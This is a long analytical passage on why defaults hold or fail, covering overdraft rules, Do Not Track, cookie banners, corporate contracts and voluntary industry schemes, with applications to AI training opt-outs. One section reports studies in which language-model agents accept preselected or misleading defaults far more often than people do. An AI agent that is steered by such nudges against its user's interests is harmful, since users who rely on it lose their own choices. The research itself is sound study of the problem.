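People leave a default when they have enough to gain. At Roshan, 57 percent of the employees who started at a contribution of zero opted in when the company offered a 50 percent match. Convictions can also lead people to leave a default. Twenty-four employees said they had not taken part because the account was un-Islamic, even though it followed Islamic principles by paying no interest.

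Some defaults push people towards the alternative. White and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Reiter and co-authors on vaccinating boys against the human papillomavirus, a cause of several cancers. Parents chose vaccination 75 percent of the time when the default was not to vaccinate, but only 52 percent of the time when vaccination was the default. White and colleagues also cite a 2004 experiment by Brown and Krishna, in which default settings for products such as computers backfired among sceptical shoppers. A sceptic can take a default as a sign of what the seller wants and refuse it for that reason.

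The Dutch donor law is the largest example. Parliament passed it in 2018, and the share of registered refusals more than doubled among the potential donors whom Jansen and colleagues studied. Distrust of a state that presumes consent may explain part of this, but the law also gave opponents of donation more reason to register a refusal. Previously, if a person said nothing, relatives made the decision and could still refuse, whereas silence now counts as "no objection". The government also asked people to choose, which made the decision harder to overlook.

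The register doesn't record why people refused, so it's impossible to tell how many were protesting against the default rather than stating an objection they had always held but never registered. Many adults never answered, even after all this publicity. An opt-out rule for AI training could divide people in a similar way. Many illustrators who fear for their income might refuse, while very few shop owners who have no opinion would.

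### What changes when software chooses?

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as operating a website, could remove most of the switching cost. An agent could find the right settings page in seconds and complete one opt-out form after another. In the delay model, *c* would fall almost to zero. But this helps only if the agent changes the defaults that its user would want changed, and experiments have found that language models often follow defaults more readily than people do.

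*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested eight language models on a game that earlier researchers had designed for people. The player picks one of several baskets of prizes and can spend points to see what is in them. In half of the rounds, the game first offers one basket as the default. People chose that basket 88 percent of the time when it was offered as the default and 51 percent of the time when it was not. When it was the default, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it practically every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it 99 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to people, at 89 to 91 percent.

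Taking the default was often sensible, because the game always offered the basket with the most prizes. Without a default, GPT-4o Mini earned 143 points on average, less than the 150 it would have earned by choosing at random, because it spent too many points on information. With a default it earned about 180, slightly more than the human average of 175. More worryingly, most of the models also accepted the default at very high rates when another basket was better. People did not distinguish between good and bad defaults either, but they accepted both less often.

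Those models are now old. The final version of the study, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), found that some newer models that reason at length before answering were about as sensitive to nudges as people, but only in some configurations. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this version covered fourteen models, including some from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families. The researchers estimated that agents this resistant to nudges could cost 30 to 100 times as much to run as standard ones.

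Newer models still follow defaults in more realistic settings. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online supermarket. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each chose between two products in six categories. The design ensured that they picked the target product half the time when there was no default. When the shop preselected it, agents kept it 92 percent of the time with reasoning switched off and 86 percent with reasoning set to high.

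Models varied widely around those averages. High reasoning cut the rate at which Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product from 84 to 48 percent, about what it would have been with no default, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the preselected product practically every time. Reasoning did not protect agents from every kind of influence. When the shop labelled one product as having the most satisfied customers, agents chose it 96 percent of the time without reasoning and 98 percent with it.

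However, the agents' instructions didn't include the user's preferences, so keeping a preselected carton of milk did no obvious harm. Halimeh and colleagues therefore show what agents do when they have little reason to prefer either option. An agent given those preferences might behave differently.

#### How the wording of a default affects models

The wording used to present a default can matter a great deal. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven language models in two games about shared resources. In one, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a common pool, which loses value if the group takes too much. In the other, each player contributes between 0 and 30 tokens, and everyone loses their contribution unless the group reaches 60. The researchers put a preset number in the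 instructions and measured how much more likely each model was to answer with that number than it was without a default.

| Wording of the default | Taking from the pool | Contributing to the group |
|---|---|---|
| The value is "pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want" | +53 points | +41 points |
| The value is "pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another" | +70 points | +43 points |
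| The value appears by default; "select whatever number you prefer" | +42 points | +15 points |
| "The system suggests" the value; "choose your preferred number" | +70 points | +32 points |

All four sentences leave the model free to choose, but the one that stresses this freedom most clearly had the weakest effect in both games. Individual models varied even more across the wordings than the averages did. When the preset was 26 tokens, a choice that fits no sensible strategy for the first game, GPT-5.4's probability of choosing it was 27 percent under the first wording and 88 percent under the second. When the preset was 18, Llama 3.3's probability of choosing it was at least 99 percent under three of the wordings and zero when it was invited to select whatever it preferred.

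Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than which model is choosing. The second game doesn't fully support this, because GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B hardly responded to the default under any wording. The method also required access to the models' probabilities, which excluded Claude and Gemini, and the researchers turned off reasoning in the GPT models. An agent that reasons before it acts might be less influenced by defaults, as some were in the supermarket. Still, a test with a single sentence can't show that a model resists defaults in general.

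Nobody has shown why models follow defaults. Boredom and procrastination are unlikely explanations, because the software completes the task without a break. Cherep and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from human feedback to go along with what users seem to want. If so, a model may treat a preselected option as a recommendation, a cause that the lottery in the Afghan study removed. The strong effect of "The system suggests" in the first game fits this explanation, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

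For opt-outs, the most useful experiment would give an agent an explicit instruction, such as to refuse AI training wherever possible, and then send it to pages where consent is preselected. None of these studies did that. If agents followed such an instruction reliably, a user could write it once and apply it to every company, like the single form that covers ten opt-outs in the delay model, though she could still put off writing it.

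## When does an interested party defeat a default?

The default at Roshan held even though employees could change it with a phone call. In 2010 American regulators expected similar inertia when they set a default to protect bank customers from overdraft fees. But many of the customers they most wanted to protect soon switched away from the default, because the banks wanted them to switch and were in a good position to ask.

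### The overdraft rule

A customer overdraws an account by spending more than it holds. If the bank lets the payment through, it lends the customer the difference, usually for a flat fee. Willis reports in *When Nudges Fail* that at banks a federal agency studied in 2006, the median debit card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27. For a customer who repaid after a week, that is a yearly interest rate of more than 7,000 percent. The 14 percent of customers who overdrew five or more times a year paid over 90 percent of the fees.

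Before 2010, most banks covered payments that overdrew an account at their own discretion and charged for them. The new rule banned fees on overdrafts from cash machines and one-off debit card payments unless the customer had agreed to the coverage. If a customer did nothing, the bank would decline the payment at no charge. The rule did not apply to cheques or regular payments such as rent. Banks called agreeing to the coverage "opting in", while Willis calls it "opting out" because the customer leaves the legal default; the term "signing up" avoids this confusion.

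The regulators cited research on automatic pension enrolment and expected this default to hold too. They also wrote altering rules to protect it. Customers had to take a positive step to sign up, so a bank could not hide their consent in the small print. The bank had to describe the coverage in a separate notice, give the same account terms to customers who declined it, and send a confirmation to those who signed up.

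A few months after the rule took effect, one large bank reported that 53 percent of existing customers who had overdrawn ten or more times a year had signed up. The share was 41 percent among those with four to nine overdrafts a year and 21 percent among those with fewer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that 45 percent of the heaviest overdraft users and 15 percent of all accounts at a small set of large banks had signed up by the end of 2010. But by 2012 some of these banks were signing up more than half of new accounts, and community banks that offered the coverage reported that 60 percent of all their accounts had signed up.

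The figures are more mixed than Willis's conclusion that the default failed dramatically. Most banks had previously covered overdrafts without asking customers, so if 45 percent of the heaviest users signed up, the other 55 percent no longer faced these fees. But regulators had aimed the rule particularly at frequent overdrafters, who left the default at the highest rate. By one estimate, banks' total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15 percent, though that total includes fees on cheques, which the rule did not apply to.

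### How banks moved their customers

Banks first made it very easy to leave the default. They sent out stamped reply cards with a box to tick, added a button to cash machine screens and stationed staff beside the machines. They also phoned frequent overdrafters at home. Signing up could take no more than saying "yes" to a bank clerk, so customers had little reason to put it off.

For many customers, banks replaced the default with an active choice. The regulators allowed banks to make new customers tick yes or no before opening an account. Some banks also made existing customers answer the same question before they could see their accounts online. The requirement at account opening may be why new customers signed up more often than existing ones.

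Banks sometimes kept asking customers who had said no. In one survey, almost half of the people who had signed up said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. Some banks also let customers who signed up cover a shortfall by the end of the day, which Willis considers a clear breach of the rule requiring equal terms.

The rule's timing also helped the banks, because they could collect consent before it took effect, while customers still had the coverage. They therefore presented signing up as a way to avoid a loss. One bank headed its page "Don't Lose Your ATM & Debit Card Overdraft Protection". Others treated the start date as a deadline, although customers could sign up at any time. A bank employee said nearly everyone agreed when told that signing up would keep their account exactly as it was.

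Many customers misunderstood what they were agreeing to. Nearly two thirds of those who signed up said they did so partly to avoid bouncing paper cheques, which the rule did not affect. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, but no such fee existed. In a 2012 survey by the Pew Center on the States, a research group, more than half of those who had paid one of the restricted fees in the past year believed they had never signed up. Some may have forgotten or confused one kind of fee with another, but bank employees also described pressure to deceive customers into signing up.

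### Four conditions for failure

Willis compares the overdraft rule with automatic pension enrolment and concludes that a protective default is likely to fail when a motivated firm opposes it, the firm has access to the people deciding, those people find the decision confusing, and their preferences are uncertain.

| Condition | Retirement saving | Overdraft coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A motivated firm opposes the default | No: employers and pension providers generally benefit when workers enrol | Yes: banks earn fees from customers who leave |
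| The firm has access to the chooser | Yes: at work and at home | Yes: in branches, by phone and online |
| The decision is confusing | Yes: in 2004 nearly 40 percent of workers could not identify their type of pension plan | Yes: many banks offered at least four ways of handling overdrafts |
| Preferences are uncertain | Yes: workers want to save but are unsure how much | Yes: most people don't expect to overdraw |

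The two cases differ only on the first condition. Confusion and uncertainty strengthen a default that nobody opposes, which helps explain why automatic enrolment raised participation so much. A worker who can't compare pension funds, for example, keeps the one her employer picked. But confusion and uncertainty also make people easier to persuade, so a customer who can't compare overdraft plans may take the one the clerk recommends.

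Credit cards provide the best evidence that a firm's motive matters. Another American default stopped card companies from charging a customer for exceeding their credit limit unless the customer had consented to such fees. The law also restricted the size and number of these fees, in practice to $35 a month per customer. Most companies decided that the remaining income did not justify a campaign to get customers to consent. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a regulator can protect a default by reducing what a firm gains from moving people off it.

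A firm can also reach people without any formal role in the choice. When Sweden introduced individual pension accounts, the government ran the process and provided a low-cost default fund. Fund companies advertised heavily, and those selling the most expensive funds were very successful at drawing people away from the default. But the government had also encouraged citizens to choose for themselves, so the advertising didn't have to overcome official advice.

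Some defaults fail even when no one opposes them. In an experiment with low-income Americans filing their tax returns, automatically putting part of the refund into savings did not increase saving. Most of the filers probably already had plans for the money. Willis therefore does not treat the four conditions as a complete list.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a web browser setting. When a user turned it on, the browser sent each site a request that companies not collect data on her activity across different sites, but it did not block them from doing so. According to The Independent's *Microsoft turns off 'Do Not Track' as default Internet Explorer setting*, advertisers had agreed to honour the request as long as browsers did not turn the setting on by default.

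In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn on the Do Not Track signal by default. IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals, reported that Microsoft's chief privacy officer called this a step towards "privacy by default". It also reported that Stu Ingis, counsel for the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, doubted that anyone would follow the signal "when it's not really a consumer choice". That October the alliance announced that its programme did not require companies to honour signals that browsers set automatically, and that its enforcement bodies would not penalise companies for ignoring them. The alliance said in a statement quoted by the trade publication AdExchanger that such a signal "represents browser-manufacturer choice".

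Advertisers had a financial interest in this argument. In a letter to Microsoft, the Association of National Advertisers (2012) warned that the default would make its members' advertising less effective. But the argument had some force. Suppose 10 of every 100 Internet Explorer users would have turned the signal on themselves. With the new default, nearly all 100 send it, and a site can't tell those 10 from the rest. If the site ignores every signal from that browser, the 10 lose whatever protection they would have had under the old default. A spokesman for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which was writing the standard, told AdExchanger that how a site could know which signals to doubt was "an open issue".

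Microsoft stopped turning on Do Not Track by default in April 2015 because sites could otherwise argue that the signal did not reflect the user's preference and choose not to honour it (Microsoft, 2015). The final text of the standard, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), requires "a deliberate choice by the user" and requires general-purpose browsers to leave the preference unset by default. It makes an exception for a browser that people choose for its privacy, because that choice can imply the preference.

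Do Not Track still failed after the default was removed. The W3C ended its work in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the signal and there was no sign that more planned to. The default therefore can't fully explain the failure. The dispute over it may have permanently destroyed goodwill, but companies were always likely to resist a voluntary request that would cost them money.

The advertisers also applied their argument selectively. They would not treat a user's inaction as an objection to tracking, but they kept tracking users who had done nothing. If leaving a setting alone is not a choice, it can't be consent to tracking. The W3C's text still allows such tracking, since a site may interpret the absence of a signal as it thinks appropriate unless the law requires otherwise.

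Do Not Track fits Willis's first condition well, but it failed differently from the overdraft rule. Willis expected websites to fight such a default by lobbying users or offering them benefits for turning it off, but websites could simply reject the signal. Banks had to persuade their customers because the law bound them to the default until customers agreed. *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (Willis, 2014) assumed that the law would enforce tracking defaults. Even with enforcement, Willis predicted that defaults allowing tracking would be too sticky and that many defaults forbidding it would not hold. A platform that objects on its customers' behalf to AI training, as Shoptet does, can expect a dispute like the one over Internet Explorer.

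### Cookie banners

Under European law, a visitor's silence has a legal effect that it lacked under Do Not Track. A site must get her consent before it uses cookies, small files that can identify a returning browser, unless they are necessary for the service, so a visitor who does nothing should not be tracked. But the firm that wants her consent usually designs the request, and it asks while she is trying to read an article or buy something. She may find the options confusing and have no settled view on them, so all four of Willis's conditions can apply.

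Christine Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested cookie banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more likely to respond to a banner in the lower left part of the screen. More of them accepted tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighting and preselecting choices also had large effects. The researchers estimated that fewer than one visitor in 1,000 would agree to third-party cookies if sites left every box empty. Later that year, the EU's highest court ruled that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent.

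Firms could still make refusing harder than accepting. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) examined consent notices on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8 percent met their minimal reading of European law. They then tested common designs on 40 people. Removing the refusal button from the first page increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there reduced it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the notice blocked the page made no difference. The exact numbers are uncertain with so few participants, but requiring an extra click to refuse had an effect almost as large as the average default effect in Jachimowicz and colleagues' meta-analysis.

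Refusing cookies doesn't necessarily stop a website from tracking the user. In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues used software to operate the cookie notices on about 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4 percent probably collected data after the software had refused. This finding is uncertain because the software had to infer what each cookie was for. Willis cites earlier studies that also found widespread breaches of European and British consent rules.

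The W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group spent its last phase trying to show that Do Not Track could handle cookie consent under European law. If sites had adopted it, a visitor could have answered once in her browser instead of on every firm's banner. Refusing would have been much easier, and the firms that wanted consent would no longer have designed the request for it.

### Steering, ignoring and disputing

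Banks and designers of misleading banners steer people out of a default. Some sites ignore the user's choice and collect data after a refusal. The advertisers who rejected Internet Explorer's signal disputed that the user had made a choice. A regulator needs to know which of these has happened, because each calls for a different remedy.

When a firm steers people away from a protective default, fewer of them stay protected, so the effect is visible in counts of their choices. Rules on how the firm asks for consent can help, as can limits on what it gains from consent. When a firm ignores refusals, the counts look normal, so someone has to check what the firm does with the data. The same is true of crawlers that ignore a website's robots.txt file. Better consent banners don't help when refusals are ignored, but inspections and fines might.

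In a dispute, the number of objections can rise while recipients give each one less weight. Asking every user to make an active choice prevents recipients from arguing that an objection wasn't deliberate, though the question may annoy people with no opinion. Lawmakers can also settle the issue in advance by giving silence a legal effect. Under the overdraft rule, for example, a bank could not justify charging a customer by arguing that she had never deliberately chosen to have her payments declined.

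Sites can also both steer visitors away from refusing and ignore those who refuse anyway. Suppose 80 of 100 visitors would refuse tracking on a neutral banner, but a hidden refusal button leads 22 of them to accept. If sites ignore 65 percent of the remaining 58 refusals, only about 20 visitors avoid tracking. Fixing the banner alone would raise this to 28, making sites obey every refusal would raise it to 58, and doing both would raise it to 80. In this example, enforcement protects many more visitors than better design does.

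### When is leaving a default a free choice?

People may also leave a default because it doesn't suit them. In *Nudges That Fail*, Sunstein (2016) gives two main reasons why defaults fail. People may have strong preferences, or someone may persuade them to choose differently with a "counternudge". Sunstein lists three possible responses: do nothing, nudge better, or strengthen the nudge, perhaps with incentives, mandates or bans.

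Doing nothing is sensible if people understood the default and wanted something else. Their choice to leave it is then a sign that freedom of choice works, and it limits the damage when a regulator has picked the wrong default. Tor (2019) points out in *Nudges that should fail?* that Sunstein accepts that some failures show nobody should have tried the nudge.

Willis concedes that the banks' tactics don't prove customers who signed up were worse off. Someone with no savings and no credit card might reasonably pay $27 to get home in an emergency. But such cases were probably rare, since transaction records showed that most people who overdrew had a cheaper source of money that day, in another account or on a credit card.

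The number of people who leave a default can't show whether they chose freely or responded to pressure. Tor argues that a nudge's failure is weak evidence of whether it was desirable, and that its success is even weaker evidence. Asking people what they think they agreed to and why gives better evidence. The overdraft sign-ups look poor by this test, because many customers were trying to avoid a fee that didn't exist, and many who paid the restricted fees did not believe they had signed up.

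Their stated preferences also conflicted with their recorded choices. In Pew's survey, more than 75 percent of people who had overdrawn in the past year said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee. Even among those who had overdrawn more than ten times, over half said the same. People may answer differently in a survey than at a checkout, but a gap this large is hard to explain if most sign-ups were informed.

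A regulator could separate preference from pressure more directly by randomly showing some customers the bank's own page and others a plain page that states the fee and requires a yes or no. If 40 percent signed up on the bank's page and 38 percent on the plain one, the bank would mostly be meeting existing demand. If only 10 percent signed up on the plain page, the bank's design would account for most of its sign-ups. No page is perfectly neutral, since one option has to come first, but the regulator could also vary the order.

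Asking customers again after their first fee, when they know what the coverage costs, would also help. The right to cancel is not enough, because a customer who has signed up has to act to leave, and the inertia that was supposed to protect her now benefits the bank.

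## Do companies follow defaults, and which ones decline voluntary schemes?

Companies also keep many defaults, sometimes to their own disadvantage, though researchers know less about organisations than about individuals. Bank customers and Roshan employees mostly decided alone, while AI developers have lawyers and a great deal of money at stake, so they might seem likely to opt out of any default that doesn't suit them.

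### Green electricity for businesses

Two Swiss electricity suppliers, one in 2009 and the other in 2016, moved their customers from conventional power to a slightly more expensive renewable tariff unless they opted out. The sociologist Ulf Liebe and colleagues tracked the results for households and about 9,000 businesses. At the first supplier, the share of small and medium-sized businesses buying conventional power fell from 97 to 23 percent, according to the University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change*. In the sixth year, 71 percent of these businesses were still on the green tariff, compared with 80 percent of households. At the second supplier, the share of businesses on conventional power fell from 99.3 to 15.3 percent.

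Companies had little money at stake. At the second supplier, green power cost businesses an average of 0.12 francs per kilowatt-hour in the daytime, one centime more than conventional power (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2017, *Heterogeneity in the effects of green energy defaults*). A workshop using 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year would have saved about 500 francs by switching to conventional power. Large companies that could choose their supplier also mostly stayed with green power, at an extra cost of around $2,300 a year, according to BBC News' *Climate change*.

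Businesses also had little to alert them to the default, because they had paid 0.12 francs for conventional power the year before. A firm that did nothing paid about the same price and missed only a small saving. But this can't be the whole explanation, because households stayed with the default at least as often even though their daytime price rose from 0.26 to 0.29 francs.

Liebe and colleagues found that the default raised the share of businesses buying green power by about 83 percentage points, both in the quarter that used the least electricity and in the quarter that used the most. If firms had weighed the extra cost against the trouble of switching, the heaviest users should have switched back most often. However, heavy users are usually bigger companies, so the larger sum may have mattered no more to them.

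Local interests seem to have made more difference. In a municipality with a nuclear power plant, 27 percent of customers (households and businesses combined) chose conventional power after the change, compared with 11 percent across most of the supplier's area.

### Takeover rules

Takeover rules involve much higher stakes because they affect who controls a company and how much its shareholders are paid. Many American states have "fair price" laws, which generally make it harder for someone who has bought a large block of shares to force a merger on the remaining shareholders at a low price. Ayres points out that Georgia's law covers only companies that opt in, while many other states' laws cover companies unless they opt out. Under the Georgia Code's *Requirements inapplicable unless specifically in corporate bylaw* (2019), the requirements apply only to a company whose bylaws specifically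 adopt all of them.

In *What Do Corporate Default Rules and Menus Do*, Listokin (2009) found that optional anti-takeover laws made an enormous difference to the rules companies ended up with. Companies were considerably less likely to change defaults that favoured managers than defaults that favoured investors. This is probably partly because the board normally has to propose a change to the company's charter before shareholders can vote on it. Managers who dislike a default can therefore start the process themselves, while shareholders have to persuade the managers first.

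Whether the default held here depended on which side could act, much as the overdraft default failed once banks wanted customers to leave it. Similarly, a default of no safety commitments suits AI developers, who would have to act to change it.

Listokin also found that companies adopted some provisions more often when the state offered a ready-made version to opt into. Companies could have written the same provisions themselves, but a standard text saves drafting costs. An opt-in scheme may therefore attract more companies if its organisers supply the wording.

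### Contracts that nobody rewrites

Asking to leave a default can also make the other side suspicious. Omri Ben-Shahar and John Pottow developed this idea in *On the Stickiness of Default Rules* (2006), using the example of a professional athlete who wants guaranteed pay after an injury and would accept a lower salary in return. The team could afford the guarantee at that salary. But if such clauses are rare, the team may take the request as a sign that the athlete is prone to injury and demand a much bigger pay cut. The Japanese reviewer 坂井 (2009) explains in *任意規定や雇用慣行の在り方が労働契約に与える影響* that the athlete therefore doesn't ask.

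The same thing can happen when the guarantee is standard. An athlete who offers to give it up might seem robust, but the team might worry that someone without the guarantee will hold back in matches. So both sides can keep a term that neither wants, even if they could change it with one sentence. Fear of what a request reveals can also weaken a penalty default, because the better-informed party may accept an unfavourable rule rather than ask to change it.

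Companies sometimes keep standard wording after it has become risky. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* examines a clause in government bonds under which the government promises to rank creditors equally. In 2000 a Belgian court read the clause in a way that few lawyers had expected, allowing a creditor who had rejected a debt settlement to block payments to those who had accepted it. Billions of dollars could depend on that reading, yet lawyers made no attempt to clarify the wording in more than 90 percent of the contracts issued afterwards. No law required the clause, so it was a default only in the sense that lawyers included it unless they changed the template.

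The explanation given there is that big law firms are under financial pressure to handle many deals, which discourages lawyers from redrafting. Nyarko (2021), in *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, found similar neglect in a wide range of commercial contracts, many of which did not specify how the parties would resolve disputes. Even very sophisticated companies therefore depend on the law's defaults. Nyarko traced the gaps to outside lawyers' heavy reliance on templates, according to Future of Sourcing's *Julian Nyarko*.

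Legal expertise therefore does little to protect a company from a bad default if the lawyer who drafts the contract doesn't bear the loss. The stakes in these contracts were high, but the wording matters only if a borrower fails to repay or the parties end up in a dispute. Companies may act sooner when a default costs them money every day, as the banks did when they could no longer charge overdraft fees without consent.

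### Comply or explain

Corporate governance codes are meant to make companies think before they depart from a default. The British code, which grew out of a 1992 report by a committee under Adrian Cadbury, recommends practices such as having different people as chair and chief executive. A listed company may depart from these recommendations, but it must disclose and explain any departure. Because the company can't stay silent, this is close to an active choice, except that only departing requires a justification. The people deciding can have a lot at stake, since the code covers matters such as their own pay and who supervises them.

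*Corporate governance in the UK* (2010), by Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud, covers 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the code rose over the period, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations that gave investors very little information. A sentence such as "the board considers its present structure appropriate" could apply to any company, whether its reasons were good or bad.

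Rising compliance is also hard to interpret. Some companies may have adopted the recommended practice because they thought it was better, while others may have complied because explaining a departure would invite questions. The second group could include companies with a good reason to depart from the practice, just as an athlete might keep an unsuitable contract to avoid looking injury-prone.

### Is silence bad news?

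The organisers of a voluntary scheme need to know which companies will stay out. The common fear is adverse selection, where the companies the scheme most needs are the least likely to join. For example, a restaurant with a dirty kitchen has the least reason to invite an inspector.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why staying silent about its hygiene might not help a restaurant. If customers know that a restaurant with a clean kitchen could prove it, they can take silence as a sign that the kitchen is dirty.

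Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each firm can either prove its quality or say nothing. Observers can't tell the silent firms apart, so they assume each one is of average quality for the silent group. When no firm has disclosed, that average is 50, so every firm above 50 gains by disclosing. Once those firms disclose, the average for the silent group falls to 25, and every firm above 25 gains by disclosing too.

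A disclosure cost slows this process and eventually stops it. If disclosure costs the equivalent of 10 points of quality, a firm discloses only when its quality is more than 10 points above what observers would assume from its silence.

| Step | Credit for silence, free disclosure | Firms that stay silent | Credit for silence, disclosure costs 10 | Firms that stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Below 50 | 50 | Below 60 |
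| 2 | 25 | Below 25 | 30 | Below 40 |
| 3 | 12.5 | Below 12.5 | 20 | Below 30 |
| 4 | 6.25 | Below 6.25 | 15 | Below 25 |
| Eventually | 0 | Almost none | 10 | Below 20 |

The process stops at the quality *t* where a firm does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. Disclosing is worth *t* − 10 after the cost of disclosure, and silence is worth *t*/2, the average quality of all the firms below *t*. These are equal when *t* is 20, where each option is worth 10.

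Every firm whose quality is less than twice the cost of disclosing stays silent. At a cost of 50, no firm discloses, so observers learn nothing from silence. If a safety test is cheap for a large AI developer but expensive for a small one, the large developer's silence would therefore be more suspicious.

The argument also requires observers to know that a firm has a result to disclose. If the firm may never have run the test, observers can't tell whether its silence hides a bad result. A firm that expects a bad result therefore has a reason not to run the test. Disclosures must also be truthful, because if firms could make up their results, they would all claim a score of 100.

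#### When observers are too trusting

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. Revealing the number cost nothing, so in theory every sender with a number above 1 had a reason to reveal it.

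In practice, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld. Senders knowingly exploited this. Their stated beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those beliefs.

When observers trust silent firms too much, the effect is the same as that of a disclosure cost. Suppose disclosure is free, but observers credit silent firms with 10 points more than their true average. Firms below 20 then stay silent, as they would if disclosure cost 10 points and observers judged silent firms correctly. If disclosure costs 10 points and observers are also 10 points too generous, firms below 40 stay silent.

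Feedback is hard to get outside a laboratory. Players in an experiment can learn the secret number seconds after they guess it, but someone who buys from a silent company may not find out for years, if ever, what it was hiding. Professional investors and journalists might be more suspicious than the players were, but the experiment can't show how much more.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable view of the American chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that members had to adopt. Such schemes often start this way. Nash observed that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public and the government distrust or consider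 inherently unsafe.

The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not limit how much pollution a company could emit. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount, so in principle any reduction could meet it, even using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, and the programme did not require an outside check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association expelled no members for falling short in the years covered by King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

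King and Lenox compared the emissions of members and other chemical firms, using reports that American factories must file with the government. The data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally pollute and measured how far each facility was above or below that level.

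Large companies, well-known companies and companies that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members, and all of these had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to be members. This is the reverse of the disclosure example, where the worst companies stay silent. King and Lenox also call it adverse selection, since economists use the term both for bad companies joining a scheme to disguise themselves and for bad companies avoiding one.

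The difference lies in what a company must prove. Firms in the disclosure example had to show their true quality, so a bad firm gained nothing by taking part. Membership of Responsible Care proved very little about a company's pollution, so a heavy polluter could use it to look like everyone else. Membership could also help a company argue after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. A long list of signatories to a safety pledge is therefore weak evidence of how careful they are, unless a careless company would find the pledge hard to sign.

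Members did not clean up faster than other firms either. In some of King and Lenox's tests, members improved more slowly than comparable firms. That gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between firms, so the evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is stronger than the evidence that it slowed members down.

Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the whole period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates its benefit.

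There are other reasons for caution. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The researchers measured a factory's size by its number of employees, so a factory that produced more per worker would look dirtier than it was. And the emissions data can't show whether members had fewer worker injuries or accidental spills, which the programme also aimed to prevent.

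### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to join a voluntary scheme to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995, compared with 1988. A company that missed its goal faced no penalty. Industry as a whole met the 50 percent target a year early.

Seema Arora and Timothy Cason found in 1995 that large companies with the greatest toxic releases were the most likely to join the programme. This helped the programme, because those companies had the most pollution to cut. But meeting the target early is weak evidence of the programme's effect. Reductions were measured from a baseline three years before the programme began, so the total included cuts that companies had made before they were invited to join.

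Researchers disagree about whether the programme reduced pollution. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon concluded in 1999 that it had reduced releases by chemical companies. In 2006 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran excluded two chemicals that companies had to phase out anyway to protect the ozone layer, and found no reduction attributable to the programme in several major industries. In 2007 Khanna and Martina Vidovic attributed the fall in pollution to a trend that would have continued without the programme. The later studies are more convincing because they did more to separate the programme's effect from cuts that were already under way.

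### Sanctions and the threat of regulation

Khanna and Damon also found that companies facing possible legal liability or expensive future regulation had stronger reasons to join the 33/50 programme. An industry can hope to prevent a law by showing that it doesn't need one. But Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry shares this benefit, including companies that do nothing, and also shares the consequences if self-regulation fails.

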